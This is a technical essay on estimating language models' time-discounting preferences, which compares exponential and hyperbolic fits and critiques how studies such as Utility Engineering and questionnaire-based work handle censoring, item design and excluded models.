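Discount curves rely on choices where the model is nearly indifferent. Suppose a model would be indifferent at a multiplier m of 2 for a 12-month delay if order had no effect, and its score for waiting, relative to taking the money now, rises by 2 for each unit of ln m. If coming second adds 0.5 to an option's score, the indifference multiplier is 1.56 when the later payment comes second and 2.57 when it comes first. The implied hyperbolic discount rate k is 0.046 per month in the first case and 0.131 in the second. At a multiplier of 25, the same model would wait about 99% of the time in either order.

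Averaging the two orders brings this model's indifference point back to 2, because the shifts are equal and opposite. Averaging doesn't help with a model that chooses almost entirely by position.

### Larger and smaller sums

People tend to be more patient when the sums are larger, which is called the magnitude effect. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* gives the example of a person who is indifferent between $60 today and $120 in a year. That person is more likely to wait when the amounts are $600 and $1,200, even though the ratio is the same.

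*Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports the same effect in language models. It also finds two other human patterns: the sign effect, in which people discount losses less steeply than gains, and the hidden-zero effect, in which stating that an option pays nothing at the other date makes people more patient. The models did not show a fourth pattern, the decimal effect, and they discounted exponentially, whereas people discount hyperbolically. The paper interprets these differences as a sign that the models were not simply repeating published findings about people. This evidence is suggestive at most, since a model could have learned some of those findings and not others.

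The study's explanation is that the models' internal representations place large sums of money closer to words about delay and the future. This association fits the magnitude effect, but finding it does not show that it causes the models' choices.

The magnitude effect is a problem for curve fitting because D(t) depends only on the delay. If a chooser is indifferent between $60 now and $120 in a year, and also between $600 now and $900 in a year, D(12) is 0.5 for the small sums and 0.667 for the large ones. Under a hyperbola, k is 0.083 per month for the small sums and 0.042 for the large ones. A single curve fitted to both gives a k between these values, which depends on how many questions the researcher asked about each.

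Fitting one curve to choices about different amounts can also get the shape wrong. Suppose a chooser discounts small sums exponentially at 10% per month and large ones at 5%, compounded continuously. If a researcher asks about small sums at six months and large sums at 24, the answers give D(6) = 0.549 and D(24) = 0.301. An exponential through the first point predicts 0.091 at 24 months, while a hyperbola predicts 0.233. The hyperbola is much closer to 0.301, even though the chooser discounts exponentially at every amount.

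To avoid this, a researcher can ask about every amount at every delay and fit each amount separately. The grid that Mráz and Shenk used would allow this, but their published multipliers pool the amounts. If patience does rise with the amount, a researcher may still be able to keep a single curve by subtracting a fixed cost from the discounted value of any delayed payment, as Benhabib and colleagues do. The fixed cost matters less as the payment grows. With D(12) = 0.6 and a fixed cost of $10, a chooser needs 1.94 times as much to wait a year instead of taking $60 now, but only 1.69 times as much when the amount is $600.

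### Leaving out inconsistent models

Researchers often drop the models that fail these conditions, as Ross and colleagues did. *Sparks of Rationality* limits its later estimates of preferences to models that reason, because those that answered directly often broke the axioms. Its main model for those estimates is Qwen3-4B, whose line for money and delay sloped the wrong way. A model can evidently pass a general test of rationality and still be unsuitable for fitting a discount curve.

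Dropping models is reasonable if the aim is to estimate k, because k has no clear meaning for a model that prefers longer waits. But the result then applies only to the models that were kept. Suppose a study tests nine models, keeps three and finds that a hyperbola fits two of them best. The hyperbola is the best fit for two thirds of the models kept, but only two ninths of those tested. The study has also found that no discount curve adequately describes the other six.

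The models that remain may also be unusual. A model that always waits passes the first three tests perfectly but has no indifference point inside the grid. A coherent but noisy model can fail by chance. If its true share of waiting rises from 45% at one amount to 55% at the next, the observed share will fall about one time in five with 20 answers at each amount, and about one time in 15 with 100. Excluding any model with a single fall therefore favours models that switch abruptly, especially when each question has few answers. Researchers can reduce this bias by excluding a model only when its falls are larger than sampling error would explain.

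## What did a direct comparison of exponential and hyperbolic curves find?

Most studies of language models pick a discount curve in advance and estimate its parameter. *Utility Engineering*, a February 2025 paper led by the Center for AI Safety, instead fitted an exponential and a hyperbola to the same answers and compared the errors. The hyperbola fitted GPT-4o much better. The hyperbola also fitted more closely in models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The researchers concluded that these models place considerable weight on the future. The GPT-4o result is good evidence that the exponential is the wrong curve for that model, but it does not show that the model places considerable weight on the future.

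### From choices to two fitted curves

The model chooses between $1,000 now and $1,000 × m in n months, where n runs from 1 to 60 and m from 0.5 to 30. Including multipliers below 1 makes it possible to detect whether the model would wait for less money. In the paper's general setup, the researchers ask each question 20 times at temperature 1, ten times in each order.

They fit a logistic curve to the choices at each delay to estimate the indifference multiplier M(n). The values of 1/M(n) form the empirical discount curve. They then fit an exponential and a hyperbola to that curve and score each by its mean absolute error, the average distance between the fitted and empirical values.

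Here is the same procedure with invented answers. Suppose that with a 12-month delay, a model chooses to wait in none of its 20 answers for $500, 2 for $1,000, 10 for $2,000, 18 for $4,000 and all 20 for $8,000. These shares are symmetrical around $2,000 on a logarithmic scale, so a logistic fit on that scale gives M(12) = 2 and an empirical value of 0.5. Suppose the same step at four other delays gives the multipliers below:

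| Delay (months) | M(n) | 1/M(n) | Best exponential | Best hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.909 | 0.944 | 0.916 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 0.625 | 0.707 | 0.645 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.476 |
| 24 | 3.2 | 0.313 | 0.250 | 0.313 |
| 60 | 5.0 | 0.200 | 0.031 | 0.154 |
| Mean absolute error | | | 0.070 | 0.019 |

Minimizing each curve's mean absolute error gives r = 0.058 per month for the exponential and k = 0.092 for the hyperbola. The exponential fits badly because the invented values fall quickly at first and slowly later. Raising r to match the six-month value of 0.625 would put the five-year value at 0.009 instead of 0.200, while lowering it to match the five-year value would put the six-month value at 0.851.

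The comparison is fair in two respects. Both curves start at 1 and have one parameter, so the hyperbola has no extra parameters that could improve its fit. The researchers also estimate M(n) separately at each delay, without assuming either curve, and then compare both curves with those estimates.

### GPT-4o and the other models

For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, *Utility Engineering* reports that the hyperbola closely tracks the empirical curve and that the exponential fits poorly.

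The evidence about other models changed between versions of the paper. In an early version from February 2025, the hyperbola's error had a correlation of −0.56 with MMLU score and the exponential's error +0.71, so more capable models tended to fit the hyperbola better and the exponential worse. In the version for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, the hyperbola's correlation is almost the same (−0.58), but the exponential's is only +0.09. That version still states that exponential fits become less accurate as models get larger, although a correlation of +0.09 barely supports this.

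The choice of models may explain the change. The MMLU axis is labelled from 70% to 85% in the early figure and from 50% to 90% in the later one, which suggests that the later figure includes weaker models.

The paper does not state how many models the correlations cover. A correlation of −0.58 would be barely significant at the 5% level with 12 models and clearly significant with 20. Even with 20 models, a measured correlation of +0.09 would be compatible with a true correlation from about −0.4 to +0.5. These calculations also treat the models as independent, but many are closely related. Of the 33 models on the paper's general list, 14 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

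The hyperbola's advantage over the exponential seems to have grown with capability. Less erratic answers could also lower the hyperbola's error, because erratic answers produce a jagged empirical curve that no smooth curve can fit closely. But if more capable models were only less erratic, the exponential's error should have fallen too, and it didn't in either version.

That growing advantage could still reflect how much the models discount rather than the shape of their curves. If a chooser discounts very little, the exponential and the hyperbola are almost identical. The table below compares pairs of curves that agree at 60 months and shows how far apart they are at 30:

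| Value at 60 months | Hyperbola at 30 months | Exponential at 30 months | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.001 |
| 0.75 | 0.857 | 0.866 | 0.009 |
| 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.707 | 0.040 |
| 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.447 | 0.114 |

If every model discounted hyperbolically and the more capable ones discounted more steeply, the exponential curve's error would rise with capability even though all the models followed the same form of curve. To check this, we would need each model's discount parameter, k, but the paper reports only the errors.

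### Does a hyperbolic shape mean more weight on the future?

*Utility Engineering* says the hyperbolic curve "places greater weight on long-term outcomes" and infers that larger models place "considerable weight on future value".

This is right if the two curves start with the same discount rate. We know that exp(x) > 1 + x for any positive x. Setting x = kt and taking reciprocals gives 1/(1 + kt) > exp(−kt), so a hyperbola with k = r is above the exponential at every delay. If both start at 5% per month, $1,000 in five years is worth $250 now on the hyperbola and about $50 on the exponential.

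But a good hyperbolic fit doesn't tell us the starting rate. Compare a steep hyperbola, with k = 0.5 per month, to a shallow exponential, with r = 0.01:

- $1,000 in five years is worth $32 now on the hyperbola and $549 on the exponential.
- An income of $1 per month for five years is worth about $7 on the hyperbola and $45 on the exponential.
- The hyperbola overtakes the exponential only after 47 years, when $1,000 is worth about $3.50 on either curve.

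The steep hyperbolic chooser cares far less about the next few decades, yet a hyperbola would fit its choices perfectly.

The experiment covers five years, so it can't support a defense of the inference that relies on the very distant future. The defense would be that the total value of a constant income over T months is ln(1 + kT)/k under the hyperbola, which grows without limit, while under the exponential it never exceeds 1/r. In the example, however, the hyperbola's total would take around 10²¹ years to overtake the exponential's.

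The hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's choices closely and the exponential fitted them poorly, which suggests substantial discounting. If GPT-4o had valued money five years away almost as highly as money now, the two curves would have been nearly the same and both would have fitted well. For example, a chooser who discounts at a bank interest rate of 5% a year values $1,000 in five years at $784, and at that level the curves differ by less than 0.01 at 30 months. GPT-4o's valuations must have fallen well below that level.

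The main text of the NeurIPS version makes a weaker claim, that the models place "nontrivial weight on future outcomes". This is easier to defend, but it doesn't depend on the curve being hyperbolic. The exponential chooser with a 5% annual rate also gives the future nontrivial weight, and more than many hyperbolic choosers do. A researcher who wants to know how much a model values the future should report D(t) at stated delays, such as one year and five years, whichever curve fits best.

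### What else could produce a hyperbolic fit?

The comparison did not include a quasi-hyperbolic curve, so the hyperbola can fit better than the exponential without being the right description. For example, suppose a hypothetical chooser is exactly quasi-hyperbolic, with β = 0.7 and D(12) = 0.5, and both curves are fitted at 1, 6, 12, 24 and 60 months. The smallest possible error is 0.076 for the hyperbola and 0.117 for the exponential, so the chooser looks hyperbolic. With β = 0.9 and the same D(12), the errors are 0.049 and 0.033, so the chooser looks exponential.

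GPT-4o's close fit is some evidence against a large present bias of this kind. The chooser with β = 0.7 values a reward one month away at 0.68 of its immediate value, while the best-fitting hyperbola puts it at 0.92, a gap that should be visible on a graph. A smaller present bias could easily go unnoticed. Adding the quasi-hyperbolic curve would require a different scoring rule, because its second parameter helps it match the data it is fitted to. One solution is to fit all three curves to some of the delays and score them on the others.

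Every choice also includes an immediate reward, so a sharp fall in value over the first month could come from present bias or from a discount rate that is high for any short wait. To tell these apart, and to test whether the model is inconsistent over time, the researchers would need pairs with a front-end delay, such as $1,000 in 12 months or a larger sum in 13.

Another possible cause is the magnitude effect, which can make an exponential chooser look hyperbolic if the amounts grow with the delay. The immediate sum is always $1,000, but in the invented data the later sum at the indifference point rises from $1,100 at one month to $5,000 at five years. Repeating the experiment with immediate sums of $100 and $10,000 would show whether the magnitude effect matters here.

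The assumption that value is proportional to money is less of a threat to the result. If value grew with the square root of money, an exponential chooser's M(n) would still grow exponentially, at twice the rate, so the exponential would still fit. A logarithmic scale would work against the hyperbola. *Utility Engineering* finds that models' utilities for quantities of other goods, such as years of healthy life, are often close to logarithmic. Suppose a chooser values x dollars at ln(1 + x/1000) and discounts that value by half every 12 months:

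- At 12 months, it is indifferent between $1,000 now and $3,000 later, so 1/M is 0.333.
- At 24 months, it is indifferent between $1,000 now and $15,000 later, so 1/M is 0.067.

If both curves pass through the 12-month value, the exponential predicts 0.111 at 24 months and the hyperbola predicts 0.200. The apparent curve falls faster than both. If GPT-4o values money in this way, its answers can look hyperbolic only if its underlying discount rate declines with delay.

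### How certain is the difference in fit?

Each M(n) is an estimate, so the comparison of the curves is uncertain too. In the invented answers at 12 months, the logistic fit gives M = 2 with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 2.4, so the empirical value of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05. *Utility Engineering* plots its models' errors on an axis labelled from 0.02 to 0.08, so a typical difference between the two curves may be no larger than the sampling error at one delay. Using more amounts and delays would reduce the uncertainty, but the better-fitting curve for some models could still change from hyperbolic to exponential if the researchers reran the experiment.

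A model may also be indifferent across a range of amounts rather than at a single amount. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" regardless of which option was listed as A. It consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. The researchers interpret "always A" as GPT-4o's way of expressing indifference in a forced choice. They support this by showing that averaging the two orders improves predictions of models' other choices.

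The resulting 50:50 split is reasonable if the model is indifferent. But suppose a model answers A in both orders for every multiplier from 1.5 to 3. Any of those multipliers could be M, so 1/M could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.67. The logistic fit still returns a single value near the middle of that range, and the error score treats that value as exact.

A bootstrap would show how much random variation in the answers affects the difference in fit. For each of many new data sets, a researcher draws 20 answers to each question, with replacement, from the recorded answers, then estimates M(n) again, refits both curves and records the difference between their errors. If the hyperbola fits better in 99% of the data sets, its lead is unlikely to be due to chance, whereas 60% would be inconclusive. The NeurIPS checklist for *Utility Engineering* states that most major results have bootstrap confidence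 intervals, but the paper gives none for the difference in fit. It links to code and data for its experiments, which may let others calculate one.

A bootstrap would not correct for the models the researchers left out. They excluded any model whose answers did not produce a consistent discount curve, but did not state the rule they used or how many models failed it. The number could be large, because most models in *Sparks of Rationality* did not respond to money and delay as expected. If weaker models failed more often, the exclusions may also have affected the trend with MMLU score.

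### Evidence from other models

No known study has repeated this comparison on newer models. Rios-Sialer and colleagues estimated k for Qwen3, Gemini and Claude models in 2026, but they assumed a hyperbolic curve to do so, and their estimates can't show that it fits better than an exponential one. Mráz and Shenk measured 12 multipliers for Qwen3-32B, which would be enough to compare the curves, but they used them to measure the effect of altering the model's activations.

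*Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations*, however, found that the models discounted exponentially. The two papers used different models and questions, so they don't directly contradict each other, but together they make it risky to treat hyperbolic discounting as a general property of language models. The best-supported finding is only that a hyperbola described GPT-4o's choices better than an exponential did over delays of up to five years, with $1,000 available immediately.

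## How much does the estimated hyperbolic rate depend on the questions asked?

The choice of questions can change the estimated rate enough to reverse a comparison with people. Rios-Sialer and colleagues estimated k for Qwen3-4B in two ways, both assuming a hyperbolic curve. A standard questionnaire gave a k of 0.0025 per day, about a fifth of the human figure. They then kept the questionnaire's immediate sums and delays but searched for the later sum at which the model's choice flipped. This gave a median k of 0.018 per day and a mean of 0.076, both above the human figure.

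These rates are per day, whereas earlier examples used months. The chooser with a k of 0.083 per month, for instance, has a k of about 0.0027 per day. A hyperbolic chooser values a reward at half its amount after a delay of 1/k, which makes the differences easier to picture:

| Estimate | k per day | Delay that halves value | Value now of $1,000 in 30 days | Value now of $1,000 in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
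| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | 0.0025 | 400 days | $930 | $523 |
| People, questionnaire | 0.013 | 77 days | $719 | $174 |
| Qwen3-4B, median of searches | 0.018 | 56 days | $649 | $132 |
| Qwen3-4B, mean of searches | 0.076 | 13 days | $305 | $35 |

### An earlier result with long delays

In 2024, Ross and colleagues reported that every model they fitted discounted more steeply than people. They adapted a 1991 experiment by Rachlin, Raineri and Cross that had tested people. A typical prompt offered $1,000 in one month or $920 now, and the model had to copy out its choice and give a reason. The prompts covered 217 combinations of sum and delay, with delays of up to 50 years.

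The immediate equivalent at each delay is the immediate sum that the model chose half the time. The researchers used nonlinear regression to find the k for which 1000/(1 + kd) best fits the immediate equivalents across all delays d.

The regression usually minimises squared errors in dollars, in which case the estimate of k depends most on delays at which the reward has lost about half its value. Raising k by 10% lowers the predicted equivalent by about $24 where kd = 1, but by only about $8 where kd is 0.1 or 10. A misfit at a very short or very long delay therefore has little effect on the estimate.

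Only three models reached this stage. The hyperbola explained 99% of the variation in GPT-4's immediate equivalents and 97% in GPT-4 Turbo's, but 57% in Gemini 1.0 Pro's. A single k therefore summarizes the two GPT models' choices reasonably well, but Gemini's poorly.

Ross and colleagues also bootstrapped a confidence interval for each k. The interval shows how much k might vary if they asked the same questions again, but not how much it would change with different questions.

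Four of the six excluded models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and two versions of Llama 2) preferred $0 now to some positive sum later. No finite k can produce that choice, so excluding these models removed some of the most extreme choices of the immediate option.

All of these models are now obsolete. The two studies also tested different models, so the contrast with Qwen3-4B's questionnaire score could come from the models rather than the questions. Comparing the two estimates for Qwen3-4B avoids this problem.

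### How 27 answers become one rate

The Monetary Choice Questionnaire, published by Kirby, Petry and Bickel in 1999, has 27 choices between money today and more money later. Each item has a k at which a hyperbolic chooser would be indifferent:

k = (later sum/immediate sum − 1)/delay.

For $54 today or $55 in 117 days, this is (55/54 − 1)/117 = 0.00016. The items form nine groups of three, and those in a group have almost the same k:

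| k at indifference | Example | Later sum ÷ immediate sum | Delays in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00016 | $54 now or $55 in 117 days | 1.02–1.03 | 117–186 days |
| 0.0004 | $47 now or $50 in 160 days | 1.06–1.07 | 157–179 days |
| 0.0010 | $67 now or $75 in 119 days | 1.11–1.14 | 111–136 days |
| 0.0025 | $69 now or $85 in 91 days | 1.20–1.23 | 80–91 days |
| 0.006 | $19 now or $25 in 53 days | 1.32–1.38 | 53–62 days |
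| 0.016 | $34 now or $50 in 30 days | 1.46–1.48 | 29–30 days |
| 0.041 | $41 now or $75 in 20 days | 1.79–1.85 | 19–21 days |
| 0.10 | $25 now or $60 in 14 days | 2.33–2.42 | 13–14 days |
| 0.25 | $31 now or $85 in 7 days | 2.73–2.75 | 7 days |

Someone who takes the money now has a k above the item's value, and someone who waits has a k below it. According to *Kirby Monetary Choice Questionnaire (MCQ)*, part of the documentation for the clinical testing program CamCOPS, the score for consistent answers is the geometric mean of the two item values on either side of the switch from taking the money now to waiting. For example, a chooser who takes the money now in the first three groups and waits in the other six scores √(0.0010 × 0.0025), or about 0.0016.

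If the answers are inconsistent, the score is the k that agrees with the most answers. Someone who always takes the immediate sum gets the highest item value, 0.25, however impatient they are, and someone who always waits gets 0.00016.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues told the Qwen models to answer as a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. When answering in one word, Qwen3-4B scored 0.0025 and Qwen3-8B 0.0016. Two commercial models, listed as Gemini and Claude without version numbers, also scored 0.0016. The human controls in the 1999 study averaged 0.013. The paper's claim that language models discount three to eight times less steeply than people is based on these results and scores for a second persona.

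The scores agree with 24 of Qwen3-4B's 27 answers (89%) and 25 of Qwen3-8B's (93%). These results are good by human standards. *Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting*, which gave the questionnaire to people, treats consistency below 80% as grounds for excluding a participant.

But consistency on this questionnaire is weak evidence that a model is trading money against time. In the table, the items with the largest proportional gains also have the shortest delays. A chooser who ignored the delay and waited whenever the later sum was at least 15% larger would score 0.0016, with every answer consistent. A chooser who ignored the money and waited for anything due within 100 days would get the same result. The models' scores are compatible with either rule, though the models may have followed neither.

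### The same items with a search

For the second estimate, Rios-Sialer and colleagues put the later sum from each bisection search into the same formula, which gave a separate k for each item. Qwen3-4B switched on 26 of the 27 items.

If Qwen3-4B discounted hyperbolically with k = 0.0025, its questionnaire score, all these searches would have given about 0.0025. Instead, half gave 0.018 or more, at least seven times that score.

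The estimated rate depends on the questions partly because the questionnaire has so few items. A chooser who takes $54 now over $55 in 117 days has a k above 0.00016, but we don't know how far above. The chooser might accept $56, which would put k at about 0.0003, or hold out for $500, which would put it at 0.071. Similarly, a chooser who gives up $31 now for $85 in seven days might have accepted $32, which implies a k of 0.005, or insisted on $84, which implies a k of 0.244. In both examples, the score would be the same whichever amount the chooser required.

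A chooser who scores 0.0016 with perfect consistency could have a mean k from the searches anywhere from about 0.0002 to 0.09. Its nine refusals and 18 acceptances put a limit on each item's k, and searching up to 20 times the immediate sum also puts an upper limit on k for the refused items. The questionnaire's single score of 0.0016 depends on the assumption that one k explains every answer.

At short delays, the search also allows much higher values of k than the questionnaire, whose highest possible score is 0.25. A search that goes up to 20 times the immediate sum can measure a k of up to 19 divided by the delay in days, which is 2.7 for a seven-day delay and 0.10 for a 186-day delay. Qwen3-4B's highest value was 0.657.

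That value alone makes up a third of the sum behind the mean of 0.076, which would be 0.053 without it. It must have come from an item with a delay of less than 29 days, since the search can't measure so high a k at longer delays. All the items with such short delays have a k between 0.041 and 0.25. If its answers were monotone, the model must therefore have refused the item's original offer, although its questionnaire score predicted that it would accept. This counts as one inconsistent answer out of 27 on the questionnaire.

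Short delays strongly influence the mean k even when no answers are extreme. A chooser who always wants 50% more to wait has a k of 0.071 for a seven-day delay and 0.0027 for a 186-day delay. The chooser who always wants 15% more, and scores 0.0016 on the questionnaire, would have a median k of 0.0025 and a mean of 0.0058 in the searches. The three seven-day items would contribute 41% of that mean.

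Researchers who give the questionnaire to people usually avoid arithmetic means for this reason. *Self-reported history of head injury is associated with cognitive impulsivity* takes the geometric mean of the scores for small, medium and large rewards, and reports its logarithm because k is highly skewed. For Qwen3-4B, the median of 0.018 is a better summary than the mean of 0.076.

Even the median is not directly comparable with the human k of 0.013, because the people answered the 27 fixed items and did not go through the search, which might have raised their k as well. The searches show that the claim that Qwen3-4B is more patient than people depends on using the questionnaire, but they don't show that it is less patient.

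The order of the options could also have affected the estimated rate. Qwen3-4B's choices were stable in the investment test, but a search ends close to indifference, where order is more likely to change a choice.

### Refusals that disappear from the mean

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also ran the searches with the models reasoning briefly before each answer. They repeated everything with a second persona, a person in treatment after eight years of heroin use. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

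| Persona and answer format | Items with a switch | Mean k | Median k | Highest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable job, one word | 26 of 27 | 0.076 | 0.018 | 0.657 |
| Stable job, reasoning first | 10 of 27 | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| Heroin treatment, one word | 24 of 27 | 0.088 | 0.033 | 1.249 |
| Heroin treatment, reasoning first | 3 of 27 | 0.226 | 0.117 | 0.511 |

With the first persona, reasoning cut the mean k from 0.076 to 0.043, but this isn't good evidence of greater patience. The median doubled, and the mean covers only the ten items with a switch. The other 17 items now had no switch. In one of them, the model chose $31 now over $620 in seven days, which implies a k above 2.7. The highest k in that row of the table is 0.110, so the mean can't include this choice.

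A mean calculated this way can fall when a chooser becomes less patient. Suppose a chooser has k values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 on five items, all with a 60-day delay. A search up to 20 times the immediate sum can measure a k of up to 19/60, or 0.317, so it misses the last value, and the mean of the other four is 0.073. If the chooser becomes less patient and every k doubles, to 0.02, 0.06, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, the search misses two values and the mean of the remaining three falls to 0.06.

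We can estimate this effect for Qwen3-4B by supposing that all 17 missing items were refusals at 20 times the immediate sum. Each then has a k above 19/delay, which is at least 0.10 even for the longest delay. A simple correction sets k for each refusal to this lower limit, as Mráz and Shenk did with their censored point. The mean k with reasoning would then be at least 0.24. The same correction for the one missing item without reasoning would give a mean of at most 0.17.

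Both figures are still too low if the true values are far above the limits. The median avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how large the values above it are. With 17 refusals, the median k over all 27 items is at least 0.12, compared with about 0.018 without reasoning. On this reading, reasoning made the model much less patient.

For the heroin-treatment persona, the mean rose from 0.088 to 0.226, but it is now based on three items. On one of them, the model switched from $47 now to a payment in 160 days when that payment rose from $924 to $925. The search stopped at $940, so a slightly lower cap would have removed this item as well. The model argued for the $47 in its reasoning at both amounts, and only the final word of its answer changed. This makes it hard to treat the switch as the point where the model valued the two payments equally.

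### What a censored likelihood would do

A censored likelihood uses the refusals without assigning them an exact k. Suppose the logarithm of k varies from item to item around an average μ, with standard deviation σ, in a normal distribution. The likelihood multiplies together one term for each item:

- If the model switches at a known sum, the term is φ((ln kᵢ − μ)/σ)/σ, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. It is largest when μ is close to the measured ln kᵢ.
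- If the model refuses even the largest sum, the term is 1 − Φ((ln cᵢ − μ)/σ), where Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point and cᵢ = 19/delay. This is the probability that k is above the limit.

The estimates are the μ and σ that maximize the product, and exp(μ) is the typical k. A refusal raises the estimate of μ because k is more likely to exceed the limit when μ is higher. A refusal at a seven-day delay raises it more than one at a 186-day delay, because the limit is 2.7 rather than 0.10.

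In the five-item example, this method gives a typical k of about 0.07 before the chooser becomes more impatient and about 0.16 afterwards. The true geometric means are 0.068 and 0.137. The estimates correctly show an increase, though the second is somewhat high, which is unsurprising with only three measured values.

The method relies on the assumed distribution to estimate how far above the limits the k values for refused items might be. If ten items have a measured k and 17 don't, much of the estimate depends on that assumption. A researcher could reduce the problem by raising the cap from 20 to 1,000 times the immediate sum, which adds only about six bisection steps per item. A model that still refuses at the higher cap is probably not weighing the amounts, so a higher k would describe its behaviour poorly.

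### Missing items at the other extreme

A search can also fail to find a switch because the model always waits. The counts in Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that their missing items include both extreme present bias and constant waiting, although they interpret a missing item as extreme present bias.

The clearest case is Qwen3-8B with the heroin-treatment persona and reasoning. It chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original items, but the searches found a switch on only 13. A model that waits for the original sum should also wait for a larger one, so it could have refused to wait at the cap only on the five items where it originally took the money now. On at least nine of the 14 items with no switch, it must therefore have waited for every sum offered. Its choice of $54 in 117 days over $54 today fits this pattern.

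The same reasoning applies to Qwen3-8B with the stable-job persona and one-word answers. A score of 0.0016 predicts nine immediate choices. Two of the model's answers were inconsistent with the score, so it made at most 11 immediate choices. Nineteen items had no switch, so the model always waited on at least eight of them. The mean k of 0.084 comes from the eight items that did have a switch, after excluding choices at both extremes.

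These counts assume that the model never refuses a larger sum after accepting a smaller one. If it sometimes does, fewer of the missing items have to be cases where the model always chose to wait, but the searches also don't identify a single indifference point.

A censored likelihood has to treat the two kinds of missing item differently. If the model waits even for the smallest premium offered, the term is Φ((ln lᵢ − μ)/σ), where lᵢ is the k implied by that premium. This term lowers the estimate of μ. If the model waits even when offered no premium, its k is zero or negative, which the normal distribution for ln k doesn't allow. A lapse rate, a small probability of answering at random, can accommodate an occasional choice like this, but not a regular pattern of them. *TestBED* (2026), a toolkit for designing experiments, includes one in its model of hyperbolic choices.

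Before answering, Qwen3-4B repeatedly generated explanations that favored the immediate money for its liquidity, even when the later sum was many times larger. This suggests that it refused to wait on most of the 17 missing items. The published counts don't confirm this item by item, but the conclusion doesn't require all 17 to be refusals. Even if the model had always waited on eight of them and never on the other nine, the median k over all 27 items would be no lower than 0.018, its level without reasoning.

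## How is a discount rate estimated directly from binary choices?

Maximum likelihood estimation doesn't require a search for indifference points, which can't be found when the language model never switches from one option to the other. The researcher writes a formula for the probability of each choice, with the discount rate as an unknown, and looks for the rate that makes the recorded choices most probable. The estimate uses every answer, including refusals of very large sums.

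Ali Goli and Amandeep Singh used this method to study OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), later published in *Marketing Science*. Both models are obsolete, so the results are only of historical interest, but the method still works with newer models.

### The questions

The model played a survey participant who earns tokens, a made-up currency. It chose between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger number later. The larger payment came 1 to 36 months after the smaller one, and its size implied an annual interest rate of 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% or 200%. For an extra wait of 12 months, the larger payment ranged from 1,050 to 3,000 tokens.

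Goli and Singh asked 63 questions, one for each combination of nine waits and seven interest rates, in 22 languages at temperature 1. They collected 100 answers per question from GPT-3.5 and ten from GPT-4, and swapped the order of the options in half of them. Some responses stated that the model had no preferences, so the researchers began each conversation with an invented message from the model agreeing to take part.

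### From choices to a rate

The formula for the probability of taking the sooner payment is

P(sooner) = V_S^(1/μ) / (V_S^(1/μ) + V_L^(1/μ)), with V = x/(1 + δ)^(t/12),

where x is the reward and t is the delay in months. Here δ is an annual discount rate, not the per-period factor of the earlier formulas. A δ of 2, or 200%, makes a token due in a year worth a third of a token now. The noise parameter μ controls how closely the choices follow the discounted values. As μ approaches zero, the chooser always takes the option with the higher value, and as μ grows, the choices approach a coin toss.

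The formula is easier to interpret as log odds:

ln[P(later)/P(sooner)] = (1/μ)·[ln(x_L/x_S) − (g/12)·ln(1 + δ)],

where g is the extra wait in months. This is a logistic regression on the log of the reward ratio and the length of the extra wait. It does for all the delays at once what the logistic fit in an earlier section did for a single delay.

The effect of reward size on the odds of waiting identifies μ, and the effect of delay then identifies δ. If doubling the later reward multiplies the odds of waiting by 4, then 2^(1/μ) = 4, so μ = 0.5. If an extra year of waiting also divides the odds by 7.84, then (1 + δ)^(1/μ) = 7.84, so 1 + δ = 2.8 and δ = 1.8.

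The model chooses the later reward half the time when the bracket equals zero, which happens when the reward ratio is (1 + δ)^(g/12). If δ = 1.8, that ratio is 2.8 for a 12-month wait and 2.8^(1/4), or about 1.29, for a 3-month wait.

### GPT-4's estimated rates

GPT-4 waited in only 16% of its answers. Goli and Singh divided the languages according to whether speakers can usually leave the future unmarked, as in the German for "I go to the cinema tomorrow". Some studies have found that people who speak such languages save more. The 95% confidence intervals for δ were:

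| Languages | Answer only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Future often unmarked (10, including German and Mandarin) | 1.715–1.948 | 1.206–1.367 |
| Future usually marked (12, including English and Russian) | 1.948–2.210 | 1.301–1.470 |

All the human studies that Goli and Singh cite for comparison found rates below 1. The made-up currency does not explain the gap, because when they asked in English about US dollars, GPT-4's rate was 1.188, compared with 0.04 to 0.3 in the human experiments that used dollars.

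The language effect is less convincing. The two intervals overlap when GPT-4 reasons first, and individual languages differed far more than the groups did. GPT-4 chose the later reward in 29% of its answers in Malay and 4.9% in Russian. GPT also translated the prompts, so the translations could explain some of these differences.

The exact rates are also less certain than the intervals suggest. Because the later reward is always 1,000 × (1 + i)^(g/12), where i is the interest rate on offer, the log odds simplify to

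(g/12μ)·ln[(1 + i)/(1 + δ)].

The model should therefore be indifferent when i = δ, however long the wait. But the design has no offers between 100% and 200%, and all the estimates lie in that gap or just above it. For the second group of languages without reasoning, most of the interval is above 200%, the highest rate offered. That estimate comes from extending a fitted line past the last data point, the same problem as with the censored indifference point. GPT-4's answers are good evidence of a rate above 100%, but weaker evidence that the rate was 180% rather than, say, 250%.

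### Why GPT-3.5 has no meaningful rate

GPT-3.5 chose to wait in 22% of its answers, and this share hardly changed between interest rates of 5% and 200%. Among answers in the same language with the same wait, an extra 1,000 tokens raised the probability of choosing to wait by 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.1 points.

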